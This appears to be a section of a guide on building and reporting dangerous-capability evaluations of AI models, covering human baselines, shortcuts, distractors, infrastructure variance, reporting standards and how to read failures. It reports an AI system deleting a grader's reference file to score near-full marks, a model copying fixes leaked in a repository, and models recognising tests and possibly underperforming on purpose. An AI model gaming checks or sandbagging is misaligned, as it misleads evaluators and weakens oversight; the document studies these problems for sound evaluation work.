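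*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, gave two people per task a soft four-hour limit and let them use an AI coding assistant. The model working alone scored below the better of the two people on most tasks. Because the assistant ran on the same model, the comparison suggests what a person adds to the model, but not how the model compares with a person working without AI.

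In the infrastructure example, the builder could time security professionals to find out how difficult lateral movement is, and time ordinary developers to find out what the threat actor could do unaided. Timing only one group would answer only one of these questions.

### When human time misleads

Security contests already record how long people take to solve tasks, so evaluators don't have to measure this themselves. Gekker and colleagues accept that first-solve time, the time the fastest team took, was a good guide to difficulty in Cybench, but warn that it may not be elsewhere. Some cryptography tasks require a program to try a huge number of possibilities. A team might see the solution in ten minutes and then wait five hours for the program to finish, so its time would mostly reflect the speed of its computer. Recording working time and waiting time separately would show when this happens.

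A first-solve time also comes from the fastest of many teams, whose members may work in parallel. Peters (2025), who used Cybench's first-solve times to estimate time horizons for offensive cybersecurity, agrees that this makes them hard to compare with other human times. This could be one reason those horizons were much shorter than METR's. Suppose 1,000 teams attempt a task and their times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. The fastest team would need only about a tenth of the typical time. Zhang and colleagues took Cybench's tasks from four contests, one of which had 4,493 teams.

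Average times can err in the other direction. *AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on AI systems, lists average human times of over 2,000 hours for some challenges. That is about a year of full-time work, so the figures probably include long periods when nobody was working. Three models each had a 10% success rate on a challenge with an average human time of 1,296.5 hours. Taken literally, that average would mean the models did the equivalent of nearly eight months of skilled labour.

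Even an accurate measure of how long a task takes people may not predict how hard it is for a model. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, 76.3% of the tasks that were hard for people were also hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of the tasks that people found easy. The agents had trouble perceiving and operating the screen, which people do without effort. Human times can help a builder choose a range of tasks, but only pilot runs will show which are hard for models.

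### Shortcuts and remembered answers

Gekker and colleagues collected cases in which a score said little about the skill under test. Each suggests a check for the pilot:

| What happened | Why the score misled | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A model submitted the correct hidden text without opening the file that contained it | The challenge was in its training data | Put a new hidden text in every copy, and confirm in the transcript that the model opened the file |
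| A debugging task compared the output with a reference file. The AI system deleted the file, produced an empty output and scored almost full marks | The grader compared nothing with nothing | Keep the reference file out of the agent's reach, and test the grader with an empty answer |
| Evaluators measured cyber skill with contest tasks such as finding a path through a maze | The tasks tested general computer science | Ask a security expert which skill each task requires, and drop those outside the threat model |

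A builder can also accidentally leave the answer in the test environment. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real software bugs. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on it with the help of an apparent configuration error. The environment contained each project's full history, including later versions with the bug already fixed, and the model copied the fixes.

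Nadgir and colleagues give examples of the shortcuts in CORE-Bench. In one task, the agent had to give the label of the blue line in a plot, which it could guess from the plotting software's default order of colours. In another, it had to give a number that it could get by counting rows in a data file, without reproducing the study.

A language model first searched the transcripts for suspicious passages, and the researchers then read every flagged task and every failure. They checked whether the agent had actually reproduced the result and made the right calculation in each success, and whether the answer in each failure was correct after all. They removed tasks on which an agent could copy or guess the answer, but accepted runs in which an agent executed only the code it needed, because the calculation was still genuine.

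One round of checking did not catch every problem in the suite that the researchers built from other scientific fields. That round left 24 tasks, and they dropped five more after transcripts from 12 further sets of runs revealed problems.

### Distractors

Gekker and colleagues give an example of a distractor in which code with a cryptographic flaw has variable names that refer to unrelated encryption standards. The names may lower a language model's score considerably, but a human expert might ignore them. The test would then measure a quirk of language models, and an attacker who noticed it could get better results by renaming the variables.

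*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) tested how misleading context affects models' search for security flaws. It kept the code fixed and varied the surrounding text, using eight models and three programming languages. The text changed how readily the models reported a flaw, but not how well they distinguished flawed code from sound code. The share of flaws they caught and the rate of false alarms rose and fell together, while the share of warnings that were correct stayed about the same.

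Suppose a model examines 100 flawed programs and 100 sound ones, and flags 60 of the flawed and 20 of the sound. After the test's builder adds reassuring comments as distractors, the model flags 45 and 15. Three-quarters of its warnings are correct in both cases, but an evaluator who counted only the flaws the model found would report a drop from 60% to 45%. A test with distractors therefore needs sound programs too. The builder should also run each task without the distractor, and keep the distractor in the main test only if a real target would contain something similar.

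### Changed details

A builder who suspects that a model has seen a task before can change the task's details and test the model again. If the success rate falls sharply, memory probably contributed to the original score.

Gekker and colleagues warn that models are good at recognising a task despite such changes. In the lateral-movement test, new machine names and addresses would hardly disguise a familiar network, so an unchanged score would be weak evidence against memorisation. Moving the flaw to a different service would require a new solution, but might also make the task harder. People should solve the changed version as well, so the builder can tell whether a lower score comes from added difficulty.

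A small pilot can easily mislead. If a model succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at the original task and 3 of 10 at the changed version, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time even if the changes made no difference.

Nadgir and colleagues changed the mix of fields when they built their second CORE-Bench suite. It consists mostly of engineering, physics and economics tasks, while the original covers computer science, medicine and the social sciences.

 

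Twelve configurations of the Codex agent averaged 94% on the corrected original benchmark and 91% on the new suite, a difference of less than one task out of 19. The agents' high scores therefore don't depend much on the original benchmark's fields. But the new tasks have the same structure and also come from published research, so developers may still have tuned the agents to this kind of task, or the models may have memorized some findings.

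### Hosting, time-outs and hardware

A pilot should also separate the model's failures from those of the equipment and services that run it. Epoch AI and Anthropic describe how far scores can move while the model and the benchmark stay the same:

| What changed | Benchmark | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Company hosting the model | GPQA Diamond | About 40 points |
| Interface for sending requests | τ-bench | 23 points |
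| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Limits on memory and processing power | TerminalBench 2.0 | 6 points |
| Memory, up to five times the baseline | SWE-bench | 1.5 points |

The first row is for the open-weight model GLM-4.6. The Decoder reports that it scored about 80% with the best of 15 hosting services and below 40% with the worst. The second row is the figure that the developer MiniMax reported for its own model.

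Some hosting companies rejected requests that came too quickly, returned empty or cut-off answers, or capped answers at a shorter length than they advertised. A few answers exceeded a ten-minute time-out. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed, although it normally resolves such errors before publishing a score. Much of the 40-point gap may therefore reflect unreliable service. An evaluator could detect this by counting errors separately from wrong answers.

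Time-outs also affected CORE-Bench, where they accounted for 17 of the 56 failures that Nadgir and colleagues classified. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 had calculated the correct result, but the 45-minute limit expired before the system collected its answer.

Anthropic's experiment suggests how to set hardware limits. When TerminalBench's resource specifications were strictly enforced, 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors. Tripling the specified resources cut this to 2.1% but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4 points, so the extra resources were now helping the model solve tasks.

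Anthropic therefore recommends setting a guaranteed minimum of computing resources and a separate, higher ceiling, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. For TerminalBench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the specified resources met this standard. This approach suits comparisons between models, but an evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous capability should allow more resources, because an attacker can rent a larger computer.

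Scores vary between runs even when the setup stays the same. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they used. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings.

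### Learning from a saturated benchmark

Most benchmarks now saturate within months, according to a discussion in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*. One response is to repair them continuously. For example, Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two with public solutions and two that every one of the latest models solved in all five attempts.

Nadgir and colleagues looked for differences between agents that CORE-Bench scores no longer showed. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. The researchers also asked agents how confident they were after each run. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence was also little or no better than guessing at separating successes from failures, so it would be of little help to a user who could not check the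 results.

The scaffold still made a large difference. GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 94.9% with the Codex scaffold but 51.3% with CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6, however, scored 100% with CORE-Agent. An evaluator who used only CORE-Agent would have badly underestimated GPT-5.4.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and another scaffold, OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. But chance could explain much of the difference. If the model succeeded at random 82% of the time with each scaffold, the results would differ on about 29% of tasks, or 11 of 39. Repeated runs with each scaffold would show how much of the difference is due to the scaffolds.

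Finally, the researchers tested whether agents that do so well alone also help people. Five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long. The true difference may be larger, since five sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit and none with it did. But the participants had co-written the study and knew when they had the agent's help, and nobody had independently verified the correct results, so the experiment is better evidence about speed than about accuracy.

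## Recording the settings and comparing results

Most published scores come without the settings a reader needs to interpret them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The record lacked at least one basic setting, such as temperature or maximum output length, for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Some 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one organisation. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in about half of cases. The audit relies on shared databases, so developers may have published some of the missing settings elsewhere.

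### What to record

The table lists what a reader needs to know, with invented entries for a lateral-movement test in the infrastructure example.

| Setting | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and threshold | Whether to release the model; success in 10% of attempts |
| Format and participants | Autonomous test, no participants |
| Model version | Release candidate of March 3, high reasoning effort, on the developer's servers |
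| Safeguards | Classifiers off; no refusals |
| Inputs | Text, including a description of the company's network |
| Answer form and scoring | Working code; a program checks whether it damaged a second test server |
| Scope | Lateral movement on 20 networks, starting from inside |
| Tools | Command line, internet, a named open-source scaffold |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per attempt, counting input, output and reasoning equally; no time limit |
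| Attempts | Five fresh starts per network, one submission in each |
| Feedback | Responses from the test network, none from the grader |
| Score | 16 successes in 100 attempts |
| Exhausted attempts | 35, counted as failures |

The last row matters because the same data would have given 16 successes in 65, or 25%, if the evaluator had left out the 35 exhausted attempts. For a human uplift trial, the record also needs the number of participants, their background and training, what the control arm could use, and how many people dropped out.

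Evaluators should also publish confidence intervals and the result on each task. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. But overlapping intervals can also hide a real difference if both models took the same questions. Suppose the second model instead answers the same 83 questions correctly and eight more. The intervals still overlap, but if the models were equally good, there would be less than a 1% chance that one of them got all eight of the questions on which they differed. Readers can see this only from the results on individual questions.

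### STREAM, the International Network and NIST

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, each with one standard for minimum credit and usually a stricter one for full credit. For minimum credit, a developer must name the model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation methods. Developers have to report token limits, time limits and the number of runs only for full credit. Token limits should be part of the minimum standard, given how much they changed scores in AISI's experiments.

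Under STREAM, evaluators should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, how much time they had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. A token cap or number of attempts will rarely be too sensitive to publish. For details that are, McCaslin and colleagues suggest sharing them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and including that body's statement in the report.

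In one of STREAM's invented examples, a model averages 52.6% over five runs with standard limits, and scores 63.7% with longer limits and the best of five answers. Even with both changes disclosed, a reader cannot tell how much the longer limits contributed, because the two settings changed together.

The International Network, which earlier went by the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes, published its guide in July 2026 for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. The guide recommends that evaluators document the reasoning effort, sampling settings, hosting company and safeguards, and explain how they combined several trials into one score. It also recommends keeping full logs and the exact versions of the model and test code. The guide doesn't cover human uplift trials, the interpretation of results or agents, although it says many of its practices apply to agents.

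NIST's draft guidance for evaluating language models and agents, AI 800-2, recommends documenting the settings, considering item-level results alongside averages, and qualifying claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the guidance treats the number of trials per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers would require repeated runs, because one model may always fail the same tasks while another with the same average fails unpredictably. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST describes statistical models that often measure a benchmark's uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

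All three sets of guidance recommend stating the purpose of the test, recording the settings and reporting uncertainty. The agreement between the International Network and NIST adds little independent support for these practices, because the Network based its guide on NIST's draft.

Neither STREAM nor the Network's guide has a separate item for feedback between submissions or for the scoring of exhausted runs. STREAM's request to flag scoring details that readers wouldn't expect could cover exhausted runs. Neither document sets a minimum budget or number of attempts. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a clear account of a weak test can earn full credit. It has only preliminary advice on human uplift trials, for which the 33 guidelines on randomised trials are more useful.

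### Two reports on the same model

Suppose two evaluators test one model on the same 100 tasks and publish these invented reports:

| Setting | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 22% | 64% |
| Attempts per task | One | Four |
| A task counts as solved if | The attempt succeeds | Any attempt succeeds |
| Token cap per attempt | 5 million | 20 million |
| Exhausted attempts | Counted as failures | Left out |
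| Safeguards | On; 20 refusals, counted as failures | Off |
| Model version, scaffold, tools, inputs and feedback | Same | Same |

Report B also gives the raw results. The model succeeded in 160 of 400 attempts and solved 60 tasks at least once. On six tasks, all four attempts ran out of tokens, so the evaluator dropped those tasks and divided 60 by the remaining 94.

A reader can adjust for three of the differences without rerunning either evaluation. Counting the six dropped tasks as failures lowers report B's score from 64% to 60%. Scoring each attempt separately, as report A does, lowers it to 40%. Of the 160 successful attempts, 120 stayed within report A's cap of 5 million tokens, so applying that cap would lower the score to about 30%.

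That leaves a gap of 8 percentage points. In report A, the model solved 22 of the 80 tasks it did not refuse, or 27.5%, so refusals could explain most of the gap. The gap could also be due to chance, because a score from one attempt at each of 100 tasks is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction.

To decide between them, an evaluator could repeat report A's test with safeguards on and again with safeguards off, with five attempts per task each time. This would measure the difference to within about 5 points. If the score is about 22% with safeguards and 30% without them, refusals explain the remaining gap. If both scores are near 30%, report A's score was probably low by chance. If both are near 22%, either the model works differently when it has a larger budget, or the reports differ in a setting that neither recorded.

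Both reports would still be useful after this test. Report A's result is closer to what an ordinary user would get from one inexpensive try. The corrected 60% from report B is more relevant to an attacker who can get past the safeguards, try four times and recognise a success.

### Matched settings or each model's best

Scores for different models are easiest to compare when the evaluator uses the same tasks, scoring, tools, safeguards, attempts and budgets. Scores reported under the same benchmark name may still not be comparable. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI tested o3 on an altered version of ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory protocols. OpenAI had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic, so the score is not comparable with scores on the original. McFadyen and colleagues warn that their scores on five benchmarks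 are not directly comparable with published ones, because they used larger budgets and at most 100 tasks from each benchmark.

They recommend comparing generations of models at the same budgets, across a wide range. Suppose model X scores 30% with 1 million tokens and 35% with 50 million, while model Y scores 20% and 50% at those budgets. An evaluator who tested only the smaller budget would rank X above Y, even though Y would be more capable in the hands of a well-funded attacker. Results at small budgets also matter because they indicate what people with few resources could do.

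Identical settings can still favour one model. McFadyen and colleagues made every model summarise its history once it reached the same length, which they chose to suit the model with the smallest context window. Models with larger windows could not use the extra room. Reasoning settings also have no common scale across companies, so the researchers ran the Anthropic models at "xhigh" effort and the OpenAI models at "high". A shared scaffold can distort a comparison much more, as GPT-5.4's low score with CORE-Agent showed.

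The argument for giving each model its own best configuration is that a competent attacker would do the same. The International Network takes a middle position, that evaluators may adapt prompts and run settings to each model for elicitation but should always score the outputs the same way. The best configuration need not use the highest effort level. A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 changed the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, from "max" to "high".

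Choosing the best configuration introduces two biases. An evaluator may spend more time configuring a familiar model, and some configurations will score well by luck. Suppose an evaluator tries ten configurations on the same 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 40% with all of them. The best of the ten scores will average about 51%.

The International Network therefore recommends using separate tasks for tuning and for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. In a suite of 40 expensive tasks, that would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score. If a model solved five out of ten, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from about 24% to 76%. With so few tasks, evaluators could tune on cheaper tasks of the same kind and keep most of the expensive ones for the final score.

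Matched settings are better for tracking progress or ranking models. Each model's best configuration matters more for a release decision, because a shared setup that suits a model badly could make it look safer than it is. Evaluators searching for those configurations should try the same number on each model, spend the same amount of staff time on each, and report both figures.

### Settings behind late-2026 results

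Anthropic's test of how well Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovers published flaws has far more tasks than most cyber evaluations. Help Net Security reports 89.6% for Mythos and 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. With so many tasks, chance is an unlikely explanation for the 8-point gap. Different budgets or numbers of attempts could still contribute, but Help Net Security gives neither. The dates of the flaws and of each model's training data would also help explain the gap, because the newer model may have been trained on reports of more of these flaws.

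The biology results for Mythos 5.2 include more detail about people and time, including the 16-hour limit. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The system card also reports that teams had significant trouble with the product and its tools, which may have lowered the results for reasons unrelated to the model's capability. Mowshowitz, who quotes these passages, objects that Anthropic should make clear what higher result would have triggered the next threshold. STREAM's "rule in" criterion covers this kind of information.

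Mowshowitz also notes that METR tested an early version of the underlying model, which was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's findings therefore do not apply directly to the released model, though an evaluator who relied on them would be more likely to overestimate its research ability than to underestimate it.

*GPT-6 Astra*, noze's review of that model's launch, reports that OpenAI measured the model's highest cyber scores without production safeguards. These scores are evidence about absolute risk, but they overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the model with its safeguards working.

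The review also gives results for different numbers of attempts on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to solve every task, four independent attempts would have raised its score to 96%. There must therefore be many tasks that it rarely or never solves, which a reader could not tell from the first-attempt score alone. To compare these figures with pass@4 on another test, a reader would need to know whether the four attempts were separate runs or submissions within one run.

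The version of a benchmark can matter more than the number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attack programs, but 39.0% on a version labelled June–August 2026. The newer tasks may be harder, or the model may have seen material about the older ones. OpenAI (2026) also changed some of the alignment tests in the system card after the launch. It added a dated note and put the results on the updated versions in an appendix, so readers can tell which version a score belongs to.

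### What a failure can show

One success proves that a model can do a task under the recorded settings, though not that it can do so reliably, provided the evaluator has ruled out shortcuts and help from people. A failure shows only that the model did not demonstrate the capability under those settings.

How much a failure should reassure a decision maker depends on how likely the test was to detect the capability. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has the capability, and the test would detect it with probability d. Ignoring false successes, the chance that the model has it after a failure is

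(1 − d) / (2 − d)

If 60% of models with a capability would pass a test, a failure lowers the chance that a model has the capability only from 50% to 29%. If better elicitation raises that pass rate to 95%, a failure lowers the chance to 5%. The quality of elicitation matters much less when a model succeeds. Even with the 60% pass rate, a success raises the chance from 50% to 98%, assuming only 1% of models without the capability would pass.

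Evaluators can't observe d directly, but they can check for reasons a test might miss a capability. They can make enough attempts to detect a rare success, confirm that few runs exhausted their budget, and count refusals and technical errors separately. They can also give the model progressively more help. If the model still fails after fine-tuning on similar tasks and a hint about the step where it gets stuck, poor elicitation becomes a less plausible explanation for the failure.

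A positive control checks the setup by running the same test on a model already known to have the capability. If that model also fails, the tools, instructions or grader may be at fault. If it succeeds, that is evidence that the task and grader work, but weaker evidence that the prompts and scaffold do, since they may not suit the model under test.

A model may also perform badly on purpose because it recognises the test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude models did. The International Network recommends reporting such remarks, and cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. More attempts will not solve the problem of deliberate underperformance, because the model can hold back every time. Fine-tuning the model to do similar tasks well, or making the test harder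 to distinguish from ordinary use, would be more informative.

In the infrastructure example, five failures with a cap of 2 million tokens would provide almost no evidence of safety. Suppose instead that the model failed all 300 attempts across many networks, with a custom scaffold and a description of each network, and almost never ran out of tokens. Suppose also that a stronger model succeeded with the same setup, and that fine-tuning and hints did not help the model being tested. The decision maker could then reasonably conclude that the model is below the 10% threshold for attackers with similar tools and budgets. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a new version of the model would be a reason to repeat the test.
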